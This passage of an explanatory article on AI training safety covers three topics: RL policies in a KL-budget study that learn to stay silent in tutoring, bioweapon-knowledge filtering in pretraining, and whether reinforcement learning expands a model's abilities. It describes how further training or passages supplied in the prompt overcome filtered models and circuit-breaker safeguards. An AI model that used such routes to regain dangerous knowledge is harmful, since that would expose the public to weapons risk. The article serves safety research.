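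GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85 per cent of pairs and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89 per cent. In longer conversations with the same budget, the 10-nat policy was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat policy was silent more often. A low average divergence per token therefore provides little reassurance, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor total divergence.

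With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always show a behaviour that the base model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy is farther from the people who produced the data than from the model that imitates them. This is a judgement, since they did not count such conversations. Mixtral also learned from general text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a model trained only on vetted lessons.

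They propose replacing the reference policy with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, described earlier, which asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. If the correct model is among them, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy does, so the improved policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the trusted policy. For example, if the trusted policy takes an action with probability one in a hundred and the imitator with probability one in a thousand, a policy that always takes that action diverges from the trusted policy by 4.6 nats and from the imitator by 6.9. An improved policy that stays within a divergence limit from the imitator therefore also stays within that limit from the trusted policy.

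The improved policy must sometimes be free to stop and ask, because every complete policy may be too far from the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy because nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. A group of separately trained networks might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic.

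### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to filter harmful material out of a base model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and another on data without any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. This filter removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase.

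This is like removing every run that used the delivery company's shortcut, including those that ended well. A more selective version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase, and it approved nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

On a test of related but harmless knowledge, the filtered models scored at about chance when they rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after their original training. Further training on even ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard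 that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood further training combined with passages supplied in the prompt. The 10,000 steps of further training took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so the computing required would hardly stop an attacker. Good training text may be harder to get, since the test and its accompanying dataset cost more than $200,000 to make.

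Filtering out toxic text has worked less well, and some models trained that way were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise facts, which appear in few documents, than for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A plausible reason is that a model without the facts is unlikely to guess many technical details correctly, but it can produce an insult with a few common words.

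### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning could bring back missing abilities. Research on maths and programming, where a program can check answers and reward the correct ones, bears on this question. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models by giving them many attempts at each question. The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters did on 821 maths questions it had not trained on.

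| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made correct answers more frequent, but it also increased the number of questions for which the model produced no correct answer. On a set of 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes the base model's solutions easier to sample and does not create new ones. They found the same pattern with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

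Three of six training algorithms compared on the same 821 questions avoided this narrowing, matching or slightly exceeding the base model at 256 attempts. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. When Yue and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.001, the trained model did about as well as without the penalty in one attempt, but much worse in 128.

This may be partly because training reinforces only what it samples. If two tokens are equally good but have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets nine times as much reinforcement on average. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) finds that this widens the gap between the most likely token and the rest. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a valid alternative can become so rare that training never samples it, and then nothing raises its probability again.

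NVIDIA's researchers trained for much longer, on a wider range of tasks. *Scaling Up RL* reports single-attempt gains of 14.7 percentage points in maths, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest model, so the penalty for moving away from the reference no longer measured distance from the original model. If each of four stages makes an answer ten times as likely, the answer ends up 10,000 times as likely as under the original.

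These gains don't settle the dispute, because the report doesn't compare the models over many attempts. The base model also often gave its puzzle answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning the format. An earlier paper from the same project argued that training can expand a model's abilities in areas the base model had not learned well.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the NVIDIA model, made the missing comparison, allowing between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts on most questions. The later of two versions of the trained model solved 48 questions that the base model had missed, but missed 175 that the base model had solved. Both the later version and the base model solved another 2,388. These totals exclude the logic puzzles, where training had helped most. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts. On a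 hard graph-colouring task, it solved 96 per cent of the problems in one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the base model, but both solved all the problems within 2,048 attempts. On some other puzzles, the base model overtook the trained model as the number of attempts increased.

Training on worked examples extended the range of questions a model could solve more than reinforcement learning did. With the same starting model and dataset, Wu and colleagues found that supervised training kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six maths tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended its range beyond that of its base model.

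*SAGE* (2026) presents a theorem that standard KL-penalised training cannot give a non-negligible probability to correct answers outside the base model's practical reach, and proposes a guided method that can. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective has no such limit. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, earns a reward of 1 when all others earn 0, and the penalty's weight is 0.05. The exact solution gives it a probability of 99.8 per cent. But drawing 16 answers from the base model on each of 1,000 visits to the question gives only a 1.6 per cent chance of sampling it. The obstacle is finding the answer, so better exploration could remove it. Judging by its title, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents tasks in a planned order.

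### What sampling shows about support

If a model solves a question once in thousands of attempts, the solution is within its practical reach, unless the correct answer was a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to hard questions. On one maths test, at least one solution had correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest questions the base model had solved.

Failures are less informative than successes because they only put an upper bound on the chance of success. By the earlier rule for clean runs, that bound is 1.2 per cent after 256 failures and about 0.04 per cent after 8,192. A softmax never assigns zero probability, so the base model gave some probability to the solutions of the 48 questions that only the trained model solved. The base model's failures on those questions mean either that training made solutions much easier to find or that the base model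 was unlucky.

Chance also affects which questions are listed as gains or losses. A model with a 1 in 2,048 chance of solving a question on each attempt will solve it at least once in 2,048 attempts about 63 per cent of the time. Testing the same model twice would therefore produce some apparent gains and losses, but in about equal numbers. A split of 48 to 175 is far too uneven to be explained this way, so the overall narrowing on those tests is real, although any single question may be listed as a gain or loss by chance.

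Developers have to watch for rare harmful behaviour in the base model that the reward would favour. In NVIDIA's setup, each training round samples 16 answers to each of 256 questions, so 1,000 rounds produce about 4 million answers. If the base model does something harmful in one answer in a million, a test of 3,000 answers will almost certainly miss it, but those 1,000 rounds would produce it about four times. If the reward favours that behaviour, training can start reinforcing it the first time it appears.
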